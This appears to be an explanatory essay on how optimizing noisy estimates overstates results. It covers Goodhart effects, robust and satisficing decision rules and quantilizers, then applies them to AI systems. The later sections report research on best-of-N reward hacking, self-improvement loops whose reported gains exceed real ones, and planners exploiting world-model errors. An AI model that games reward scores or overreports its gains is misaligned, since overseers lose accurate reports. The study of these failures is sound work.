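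| Threshold | Plans above it | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 32 | 9.95 |
| 20 | 1 in 3,600 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 1 in 170,000 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 1 in 1.7 million | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 5.1 |

A short search nearly always finds a good plan, but an enormous search does hardly better than picking at random, which gives 5 on average. The usual discount, which assumes normally distributed noise, does not reveal this problem. Because the errors have a standard deviation of only about 1.7, compared with 5 for the true values, it reduces an estimate of 100 to about 90, when the correct figure is about 6.

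Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let V be a plan's true value and X the error, so that the estimate is V + X. The theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, the cause is nearly always one huge error and not two fairly large ones.
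- V has a much thinner upper tail than X. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

As the threshold t rises, E[V | V + X ≥ t] then approaches E[V], so plans with extremely high estimates are worth no more on average than plans picked at random.

A plan can pass a high threshold because its error is huge, its true value is huge, or both are fairly large. Under these conditions, nearly all the plans that pass have a huge error, and a higher true value hardly improves a plan's chance of passing. To pass a threshold of 1,000 in the example, a worthless plan needs an error of 1,000 and a good one needs an error of 990, which is almost as rare.

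Normally distributed errors behave differently, because an error of 1,000 is vastly rarer than one of 990. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises if the error X is independent of the true value, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and true values have no upper limit.

### Errors that depend on the plan

Thin tails are not enough if some kinds of plan are harder to evaluate than others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The estimates are exact for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1, while the plans in between have normal errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every true value. Yet nearly all the extremely high estimates belong to mediocre plans, because an error of five standard deviations is far more common than a true value of ten. The average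 value of the selected plans approaches 1, however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the mediocre plans worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass, so they dominate.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when errors and true values are correlated. If both are normal, with variances a and b for the true values and the errors and a covariance of c, the share of a high estimate that is real is

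(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With c = 0, this is the usual discount factor α. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If the standard deviation is 10 for true values and 20 for errors, and their correlation is −0.8, the share is −1/3, so each extra unit of estimated value lowers the expected true value by a third of a unit.

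In the heavy-tailed example, worse plans tend to have larger errors. Suppose all plans are worth 1 on average and an error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Plans with estimates above 100 are then worth only about 0.0001 on average. As that threshold rises, their average value falls towards zero, the lowest possible value.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that optimizing too hard against such scores lowers the true quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on quality. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures the upper tail of the scores for each question and uses it to set how cautiously to select an answer. This can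 help only to the extent that the tail of the scores reveals the errors.

### Bets with unknown odds

Decision theorists have studied how to choose when no single probability distribution seems justified. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is that colour.

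People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A either way. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and no single probability can explain it. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on black must think that black has less than a 50% chance in urn B. The same reasoning applies to red, but the two chances can't both be below 50% because they must add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maxmin expected utility, values each option at its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. Suppose a bettor thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls and cares only about the expected payout. Either bet on urn B is then worth $40, and either bet on urn A is worth $50.

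The rule follows from a few conditions on preferences. In ordinary expected utility theory, mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of them is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) require this only if the third option gives the same result in every state of the world. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, a bettor who tosses a coin to choose between black and red in urn B wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50.

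They prove that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions and some standard ones acts as if maximizing the lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. Distributionally robust optimization uses the same calculation, but here the set comes from the planner's own preferences, so two planners with the same evidence may have different sets. The rule lets a planner choose without a trusted error bound, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

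A later defence of the approach, *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, distinguishes two ways to justify a choice. A choice is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. A planner who reports whether a choice is objectively rational or only subjectively rational shows whether it depends on caution.

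### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would give urn B a probability too, partly because maxmin bettors can be led to act against their own plans. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from urn B. A bet pays $100 for heads and black or for tails and red. It wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so a maxmin bettor values it at $50 and would refuse to sell it for $45.

If the bettor then sees that the coin landed heads, the bet becomes an ordinary bet on black, worth $40. After tails it becomes a bet on red, also worth $40. So the bettor will now sell for $45, whichever way the coin landed. A Bayesian can't end up in this position, because the value a Bayesian puts on a bet before new information arrives is always the average of its possible values afterwards. The maxmin bettor can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how to respond to each result, but has to stick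 to that decision.

Worst-case rules also ignore how plausible each distribution is. Scarf's rule, for example, guards against demand that is always either 85 or 160, which nobody with ordinary sales records would expect.

However, a Bayesian who gives each colour in urn B a 50% chance treats not knowing the mix the same as knowing that it is half and half. That does no harm in a single bet if the bettor picks the colour at random. But caution makes sense if the person offering the bets filled the urn and also decides which bets to offer. It makes sense for similar reasons when choosing a plan from a long list, because the plan that looks best tends to be one whose value was overestimated, which is known as the optimizer's curse.

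### Starting from a target

A planner who can't say how large the errors are may still know what result would be good enough. Take the earlier pair of near-duplicate assets, with expected returns of 6% and 5% above a risk-free investment. Suppose the investor can short sell up to 100% of their wealth in the second asset, and puts a share w, between 1 and 2, in the first. If each forecast may be off by e percentage points, the lowest possible expected return is

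5 + w − e(2w − 1).

| Portfolio | Forecast return | Points lost per point of error | Lowest return if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 6% | 1 | 4% |
| 125% / −25% | 6.25% | 1.5 | 3.25% |
| 200% / −100% | 7% | 3 | 1% |

Yakov Ben-Haim developed **info-gap theory**, a method for choosing the plan that can tolerate the largest error before it misses its target. For a target of 5%, the best choice is to put everything in the first asset (the 100/0 portfolio), which tolerates an error of 1 point. The 200/−100 portfolio tolerates only two thirds of a point. For a target of 5.8%, the 200/−100 portfolio is the better choice because it tolerates 0.4 points. The 100/0 portfolio tolerates only 0.2, since its predicted return is so close to the target.

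**Robust satisficing.** Long, Sim and Zhou's method instead limits how fast the result falls below the target as the error grows. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, state it as finding the plan with the smallest α for which

cost under p ≤ target + α × distance from the estimate to p

holds for every possible distribution p. With a target return of 5.8% and no limit on the errors, α is 1 for the 100/0 portfolio and 3 for the 200/−100 portfolio. Robust satisficing therefore prefers the first, while info-gap theory prefers the second. If the forecasts are off by 0.3 points, only the 200/−100 portfolio still reaches the target. If they are off by 2 points, both miss it, but the 100/0 portfolio can earn no less than 4% and the other may earn only 1%.

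*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) calls α a plan's fragility and treats it as infinite if the plan misses the target even when the estimate is right. Its method for repeated decisions chooses the least fragile action each time and learns from the results. Long and colleagues' version protects a plan's expected result, while an extension in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) protects the result that actually occurs.

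According to *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), Long and colleagues found in numerical tests that their satisficing plans dominated those from data-driven robust optimization. The plans themselves may not be new, however. Kurtz and van Parys prove that under common convexity conditions, at least one of the best satisficing plans is also an ordinary robust plan for some size of uncertainty set. When the best plan is unique, any advantage must then come from the target being easier to choose well than the size of the set. This could matter in practice, because a manager can often name an acceptable cost but not a size for the set.

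### When the starting estimate is a guess

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory searches outwards from one estimate and stops at the first failure. If the uncertainty is severe, that estimate may be badly wrong, and a plan's performance near it is little evidence of how the plan would perform elsewhere.

Suppose demand could be anywhere from 0 to 200 and the estimate is 100. Plan A reaches the target if demand is between 80 and 120. Plan B reaches it unless demand is between 105 and 110. Plan A ranks higher under info-gap theory because it tolerates an error of 20, while plan B tolerates only 5. Yet plan A succeeds across 20% of the range and plan B across 97.5%. If the estimate had been 150, plan A would have failed even with no error, and plan B would have tolerated an error of 40.

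The objection is strong when the estimate is little more than a guess, and weaker when the estimate rests on good data or when results get steadily worse as the error grows, as they do for the portfolios. Robust satisficing also measures errors from a single estimate, but it doesn't stop at the first failure. Plan B's shortfall between 105 and 110 would count against the plan only in proportion to the size of the shortfall.

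Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is a version of the older worst-case approach that maximizes the size of the tolerable error. That doesn't make it useless, but the criticisms of worst-case rules then apply to it too.

### Competing with a planner who knew the error

Kurtz and van Parys designed globalized adversarial regret optimization (GARO) for what they call wild predictions. These come from machine-learning models that are usually accurate but have no useful error bound. The only provable bound may be so large that a robust plan based on it is useless.

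For each possible size of error, GARO measures the gap between a plan's worst result and the highest worst result any plan could achieve. It picks the plan whose largest gap is smallest. Suppose the investor's forecasts could be off by anything from 0 to 2 points. If they are exact, the 100/0 portfolio earns 1 point less than the best alternative. If they are off by 2 points, the 200/−100 portfolio's worst result is 3 points below that of the best alternative. The 125/−25 portfolio has a gap of 0.75 points at both extremes and a smaller one in between. No other portfolio has a smaller maximum gap, so GARO picks this one. Its worst result is at most 0.75 points below what an investor who knew the size of the error could guarantee.

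The planner still has to name a largest possible error, but a rough figure may be enough. If the limit is 4 points instead of 2, the best portfolio is 112.5/−12.5 and its largest gap is 0.875 points.

Minimizing ordinary regret can give less protection than the nominal plan does. In an example from Kurtz and van Parys, a company chooses where to build a hub to serve its customers. The location with the lowest ordinary regret did worse in the worst case than the nominal location at every size of error, because minimizing regret traded protection for gains in favourable cases.

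GARO doesn't guarantee a small gap. If customers can live arbitrarily far away, the gap in the hub example grows without limit wherever the hub is placed. The planner then has to allow larger gaps for larger errors and decide how fast the gap may grow with the error. When the gap is large, the planner at least learns that no plan does well across all error sizes. Kurtz and van Parys report that in experiments, GARO gave a better balance between average and worst-case results on new data.

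### Choosing at random from the better plans

All these methods look for the single best plan according to a more cautious score. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a different approach, called a quantilizer, for AI systems whose stated goals leave out something their operators care about. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would be likely to try, ranks them by estimated value, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

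If q is 1%, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to pick any given plan as a random draw from the ordinary distribution, so its expected harm is at most 100 times as high. In general, the factor is 1/q. If ordinary plans cause an average of $1,000 of harm that the estimates leave out, a 1% quantilizer causes at most $100,000 on average. It reaches that limit only if all the harm comes from plans in the top 1%. A maximizer has no such limit, because it may choose the same plan every time, and that plan could be extremely rare in the ordinary distribution and cause $1 billion of harm.

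The harm can also be the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value. A quantilizer then needs a limit only on the average overestimate among ordinary plans, whereas the elementary bound on lost value needed a limit ε on the error for every permitted plan. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other method can achieve a higher expected estimate without raising any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

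The limit must apply to each plan, because a planner can stay close to ordinary behaviour on average, as measured by relative entropy, and still cause far more expected harm. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million causes $1 billion of harm. A planner who chooses that plan 1% of the time and behaves normally otherwise has a relative entropy of only about 0.08 from ordinary behaviour, compared with 4.6 for a 1% quantilizer. But the expected harm is $10 million, a hundred times the quantilizer's maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, a planner can make the average estimate arbitrarily high and the relative entropy arbitrarily small while gaining almost nothing in true value.

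A simple alternative with the same limit is to draw 100 ordinary plans and pick the one with the highest estimate. Each plan has 100 chances to be drawn, so its probability of being picked is at most 100 times its ordinary probability. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, picking the best of n avoids the most severe failures, because the expected score can grow no faster than about a power of log n.

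### What the quantilizer's guarantee assumes

The guarantee is useful only if ordinary plans are safe enough on average, which is hard to check. The one plan in a million that causes $1 billion of harm adds $1,000 to the average harm, but a test of 10,000 random plans would miss it 99% of the time. The ordinary distribution can also change. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* describes schools that reward teachers for their pupils' test scores. If every teacher learns to exploit the tests as far as possible, hiring at random from the better scorers no longer limits the damage.

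The guarantee also assumes that the effects left out of the estimates can only be harmful. If they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer may discard the ordinary plans with the greatest hidden benefits. *When to use quantilization* points out that copying the ordinary distribution is then the only approach with a guarantee. But if the possible harm has a known and acceptable limit, the planner may do better by choosing the plan with the highest estimate.

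In repeated use, the factors can multiply. MIRI notes that Taylor's basic method performs poorly in such cases. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which occurs 1% of the time in ordinary behaviour, so that the disaster happens once in a million attempts. A 1% quantilizer that chooses each step separately might take all three every time. Choosing among complete sequences of steps keeps the factor at 100, but the planner then has to rank whole sequences in advance.

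### How much value does a smaller search lose?

A smaller q gives a higher expected estimate but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the estimates of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and are correct apart from some hidden harm. The guaranteed expected value is the average estimate in the top fraction q of plans, minus the average harm of ordinary plans divided by q.

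| q | Average estimate | Guarantee if ordinary plans cause harm of 1 on average | Guarantee if they cause harm of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 99 | 99.99 |
| 10% | 135.1 | 125.1 | 135.0 |
| 1% | 153.3 | 53.3 | 152.3 |
| 0.1% | 167.3 | −832.7 | 157.3 |

The best of these four settings is 10% if the average harm is 1, and 0.1% if it is 0.01. A planner who can't estimate the harm to within a factor of 100 therefore can't tell how far to search. The method replaces a limit on every error with a limit on an average, but someone still has to supply the new limit.

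If errors are normally distributed and nothing harmful is hidden, searching less can give up much of the benefit. In the earlier example of a million options whose true values varied three times as much as the errors, the winner's true value was 13.8 standard deviations of the error above the average option's. A 1% quantilizer would gain about 7.6, which is 45% less. But searching less does better with the heavy-tailed errors in the first example of this section, where picking at random from the top 1 in 32 plans gives an average value of 9.95, compared with 5.1 for the top 1 in 2 billion.

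## What changes when an AI system writes the plan?

Until recently, a person had to turn a practical problem into mathematics before a solver could work on it. A language model can now do that from a written description, then run the solver and report the expected gain. Errors can therefore enter before the solver starts, and a certificate of optimality doesn't rule them out.

Suppose the drug company asks a language model to plan its purchases, and the model leaves out the requirement for active agent. The best plan would then be to buy no raw material and make as many packs as labour and equipment allow. A solver would find this plan and could prove it optimal.

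AI systems also use estimated scores to choose among their own instructions, answers and actions, which exposes them to the optimizer's curse.

### Optimal solutions to the wrong problem

*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) reports results for 11 general-purpose language models on 561 optimization tasks each. The models wrote programs, which a solver ran. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 programs, but 338 of those (7.3%) gave the wrong value. Claude Opus 4.6 had more results marked optimal than GPT-5.5 (478 to 470) but fewer correct ones (442 to 447).

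According to *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), nearly all such errors arise when the language model translates the problem, because the solvers are reliable. In one set of tests with three language models, at least 83.8% of the wrong answers broke a constraint of the correct problem. Only a small share met every constraint but fell short of the best plan. *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues these errors, including programs that maximize a cost they should minimize. The resulting plan can satisfy every constraint and still be close to the worst possible.

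Many systems send the solver's error messages back to the language model so it can fix its program. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) estimates that this addresses only 21% to 31% of failures. In the rest, the program runs but solves a different problem from the one intended. *PEARL* (2026) describes a model trained with a solver. Its programs crashed less often, so most of the remaining failures were programs that ran but were mathematically wrong.

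The survey also describes a check that changes a number in a constraint and sees whether the optimal value changes. If it doesn't, the constraint may be missing, although a constraint with plenty of slack can give the same result. This check raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% for a Claude Opus model. *VeriSimpl* (2026) instead uses simplified versions of a problem and compares the solver's results with the language model's own reasoning about them. It occasionally approves a wrong program because the model misread the description and repeated the mistake in the check.

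### Plans that have to work on new data

Even a correct translation can produce a fragile plan if it treats uncertain inputs as exact. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of this in *DAOpt* by giving GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 written problems and past data. In one problem, five warehouses supply seven stores at the lowest transport cost. A plan based on average demand has no slack, so if each store's demand is independent and equally likely to be above or below average, the plan satisfies all seven stores only 1 time in 128.

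In DAOpt, the language model describes the uncertainty, and RSOME, a software package for robust optimization, handles the duality steps. The table compares DAOpt's distributionally robust plans with the plans the models produced from average inputs when prompted directly.

| | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, DAOpt | DeepSeek-V3, direct | DeepSeek-V3, DAOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a usable solution | 11% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
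| New cases in which the plan was feasible | 27% | 80% | 27% | 71% |
| Feasible cases with a worse result than forecast | 73% | 1% | 47% | 10% |

The feasibility figures cover only problems for which the system produced a solution, so the columns may describe different sets of problems. If every unsolved problem counts as a failure, DAOpt's plans worked in about 25% of cases with GPT-4o and 22% with DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 3% and 10% for the direct plans.

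Part of the improvement came from asking for a robust plan. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one directly, feasibility rose from 27% to 57%, and DAOpt's version of the same method reached 68%. Without the software package, the models often picked one scenario that looked bad and solved the problem only for that scenario, which doesn't protect against the others.

### Can newer models do the mathematics?

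Both of those language models are now several generations old, and newer ones can often derive a robust counterpart themselves. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AutoREM, a system that gives the language model written lessons from earlier mistakes.

AutoREM builds the list by working through training problems. When the model gets one wrong, a second language model proposes changes to the lessons. AutoREM keeps a change only if it fixes that problem and doesn't spoil the answer to any of up to four other problems. After every eight training steps, it tests the list on 64 validation problems and returns to the best earlier version if accuracy has fallen. The final list had eight lessons.

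On 64 new problems, the lessons raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 87.5% to 97.4%. The same lessons raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.6% to 96.9% without further training. Accuracy was lower, at 81.3%, when the system started from an ordinary written description instead of a mathematical model. That test had only 32 problems, and the best competing method scored 75.0%, which is two fewer problems solved.

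In *RobustOPT*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report even better results for a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With step-by-step reasoning switched off and no guidance, it passed 81 of 256 tasks. Guidance taken from the research literature raised this to 241. With reasoning switched on, it passed 255 without guidance. These problems had at most eight decisions, but the model also solved all 40 tasks in another set on its first attempt, including some with 50 to 80 decisions. For standard kinds of uncertainty, deriving the robust counterpart is therefore no longer the main obstacle.

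### When the right answer hides a wrong model

Chen and colleagues marked a robust counterpart as correct if its optimal value matched the known answer. Jin and colleagues show why that isn't enough. Suppose a buyer splits an order of one unit between two suppliers. When supplier 1 adds a surcharge of ξ, supplier 2 adds 1 − ξ, where ξ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Supplier 1 also charges a premium of a. If the buyer gets a share x from supplier 1, the true worst-case cost is

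ax + max(x, 1 − x).

A careless derivation lets both surcharges reach their maximum at once, which gives ax + 1. With a premium of 2, both formulas lead the buyer to order everything from supplier 2 at a cost of 1, so checking the optimal value doesn't reveal the error. If the premium later falls to zero, an even split costs only 0.5 in the worst case, but the wrong formula still gives a cost of 1 for every split, so the buyer has no reason to choose the even one.

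A missing constraint can stay hidden in the same way. Suppose a buyer needs ten units. Supplier A charges $1 per unit and supplier B charges $2, but in bad conditions B can deliver only four units. A program that omits B's limit still gets the right answer, because buying everything from A is cheapest. If the buyer later has to buy six units from B, the program accepts an order that B may be unable to fill.

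RobustOPT, a system for building robust models with a language model, checks for such errors by comparing the cost and feasibility of many decisions under the language model's program with an independent calculation from the original uncertain model. This doesn't require knowing the true optimum. One program had the correct optimal value of −12.60, but its results differed from the original model's at 54 of 205 tested decisions. One of its constraints had a sign error, so it accepted plans that violated the correct constraint even with no uncertainty.

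The check can also correct a plan whose guarantee is too high. In a portfolio problem, a program found the right allocation but reported a guaranteed return of 13.654, when the true guarantee was 13.196. The check supplied a scenario in which the return fell below the reported guarantee. After two rounds of repairs, the program gave the same allocation with the correct figure.

Jin and colleagues altered 256 correct models to measure how many errors the check finds. In 211 cases, the change affected cost or feasibility somewhere and left a finite optimal value. Comparing optimal values caught 136 of these, testing many decisions caught 181, and the two together caught 192. Both methods missed the other 19, so passing the check doesn't prove that a program is correct.

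The check also doesn't test whether the original model describes the real problem. In some industrial problems, the original model and the program shared the same omissions, so the check found no disagreement. One resulting order used more modes of transport than the problem allowed. RobustOPT therefore shows the user the original model before deriving anything from it, and asks about choices that the description leaves open. For example, a service provider had to decide whether several cost factors could all reach their worst values at once. The optimal worst-case cost was 8,389 yuan if they couldn't and 9,761 yuan if they could.

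### Systems that grade their own changes

Some AI systems improve themselves by proposing a change, scoring it on a small set of tasks and keeping it if the score goes up. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied how far such scores can be trusted. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems.

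In each of 20 rounds, the model received its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The system replaced the current instruction if the best new version scored higher on a fixed set of selection items. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs. Those runs used Qwen2.5 models in four settings, with eight runs for each setting and rule.

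Depending on the setting, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by an average of 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. If a rewrite changes whether one answer in ten is correct, its measured gain has a standard error of about 8 points with 16 items and 2 points with 256, so a small set can easily make a bad change look good.

Most rewrites after the first round were harmful. In earlier runs that scored every version on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. Keeping only apparent improvements makes the bias worse. If a rewrite is actually 8 points worse and the standard error is 8 points, the system accepts it about 16% of the time, and in those cases it looks about 4 points better on average.

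Using more items to select instructions sometimes led to better instructions as well as more accurate scores. On question classification, going from 16 to 256 items raised the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On mathematics, no method gained more than 3.1 points.

**Stricter acceptance rules.** Hu and Tang tried three alternatives to keeping any version with a higher score:

- a Bayesian rule that accepted a version only if its expected true gain was positive, using a prior from earlier runs;
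- a rule that chose the best version on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half;
- a standard significance test at the 5% level.

None of these rules reliably improved the final instruction. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule ended an average of 2.1 points below simple acceptance and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, though neither overall difference was statistically significant. The significance test did much worse on question classification, losing 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because it rejected too many real improvements.

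One possible reason is that the system reuses its selection items. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, which later versions have to beat. Simple acceptance may therefore already be stricter than it looks, although Hu and Tang didn't isolate this effect.

Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that weren't used for selection did help. This audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a run with 16 selection items. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items.

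The problem also appeared with newer models and better starting points. When Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction and had 16 selection items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on bank queries, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and didn't change on the second. With GEPA, a widely studied program for improving instructions, and 16 validation items, the reported gain on question classification was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. On bank queries, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2.

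The largest model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, and the systems changed only written instructions. The experiments don't show how large the bias is for stronger systems that rewrite their own code or tools, but scoring changes on a small, reused set of tasks would create the same kind of error in those systems.

### Choosing the best of many answers

A language model can also generate N answers to a question and return the one that scores highest on a reward model, which predicts how much people would like each answer. This method, called best-of-N, needs no further training, but a larger N can make the returned answer worse.

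Suppose the reward model ranks answers from 0 to 100, and each answer's true value equals its rank, except that the top 5% are worthless answers that happen to fool the reward model. The average true value of the chosen answer is then

100 × N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1).

| Answers generated | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 4 | 62 |
| 16 | 39 |
| 64 | 4 |

The reward model's score keeps rising, while the true value peaks at four answers and then collapses. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for best-of-N and some similar methods, the average true value either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once.

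They looked for this pattern in 12,600 answers that a language model had written to each of 800 prompts. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and they trained much smaller reward models to imitate it from pairs of answers. For some of the small models, they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the true score rose and then fell as N grew. In others, the small reward model was misleading from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

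Since there is at most one peak, a planner with some true scores can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for this and for tuning a softer rule, which picks one of the N answers at random but makes high-scoring answers more likely to be picked. The true scores are hard to get because they have to come from people or from a better, more expensive judge. Another option is to average several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that earlier research found this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

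Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Earlier theoretical work had found it suboptimal for maximizing average true reward. Sriraman and Block instead judge it by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model. People usually judge answers in pairs, so a win rate is often easier to measure than a numerical reward.

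Let ε be how often the reward model misjudges a pair of ordinary answers. Sriraman and Block compare best-of-N with any ideal way of answering and show that its win rate falls short by at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

1. **Reward hacking:** N × ε × ln(1/ε), which grows with N.
2. **Limited search:** a measure of how much the ideal depends on answers that the language model would rarely produce in N attempts, which shrinks as N grows.

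They also prove that, in general, no method that only samples and scores answers can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N is therefore close to optimal if N is well chosen, but reward hacking still occurs if N is too large.

The disagreement is about what counts as a bad result. If 99 answers in 100 beat an ordinary answer and the other is disastrous, the win rate is still 99%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's writing style. For a plan that could bankrupt a company, the average true value is a better measure, and the favourable theorem doesn't apply to that average.

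Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that can't get worse from too much sampling. Like Taylor's quantilizer, it fixes the fraction q in advance, so generating more answers only makes the cut-off more precise.

### Planning inside a learned model

Robots and game-playing systems often plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. A planner uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, give the example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the world model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner may choose that path because of the error.

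*SAFER* (2026), a paper on automated driving, explains that the danger is greatest in situations missing from the training data. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) tested three families of world model on 26 Atari games and found that errors in the predicted score were concentrated where the player earned a reward or the game ended. A model can therefore predict nearly every frame correctly and still be wrong about how well a plan will work.

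Direct measurements of overestimation are mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared plans' predicted and actual results in a simulated navigation task. Every planner overestimated its results, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 points at 30 steps. A planner that followed the model's gradients, which might have exploited the model's errors more effectively, overestimated by about as much as planners that sampled actions at random. The likely cause of the overestimation was a part of the model that the researchers had trained to give optimistic estimates. But because all the planners were optimizing, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from optimization.

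*Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual results in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that short plans and replanning after every step probably helped. But replanning isn't always enough. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead and never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23% of attempts. Replanning after observing the result of each action raised this only to 30%, partly because five steps were too few to judge progress towards a distant goal.

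One remedy is to use the planner less often. *Second Thoughts* (2026) combines a planner with a policy that acts without searching, and follows the plan only if the plan's predicted advantage exceeds the normal variation in the policy's results. The method matched or beat the strongest alternative on 15 of 18 simulated control tasks.

Another common safeguard is to train several models and act cautiously when their predictions disagree. Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) show how this can fail. They trained models on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The training data included no such zone, and the models all made the same mistake, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

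Their own method compares each prediction with what the robot observes next. It then draws a ball around the next predicted state and judges safety by the worst state inside it, which makes the ball an uncertainty set that changes size as the robot moves. In their experiments, the radius starts at a limit set from earlier recordings and then follows a percentile of recent errors, with a target of 20% of errors falling outside the ball. The method raises the percentile by 4 points after an error that falls outside and lowers it by 1 point after any other error, so the changes balance when one error in five falls outside.

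In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose at once and the car steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they fed the world model outdated camera images, their method rescued about twice as many failing attempts as the best alternative. In a simulated task, the method's extra caution also left more attempts unfinished.

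The method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it works if the first errors are small and leave time to stop, as they did for the car. It can't prevent a disaster that is itself the first visible error. Cao and Bansal give no formal guarantee of safety.

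## How should an overseer judge a provably optimal plan?

A company or regulator deciding whether to act on an AI system's plan may not have time to check every step by hand. One proposal is to require a proof with each plan. A small program can then check the proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

### Accepting plans on proof

This approach, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

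A safety proof shows that a plan's effects stay within a limit, not that the plan is optimal. For example, a specification might allow a delivery plan at most a 1% chance of leaving a hospital without a drug. A mediocre plan could meet that limit while the best-scoring plan exceeds it. Safety proofs and optimality proofs both assume a description of the world.

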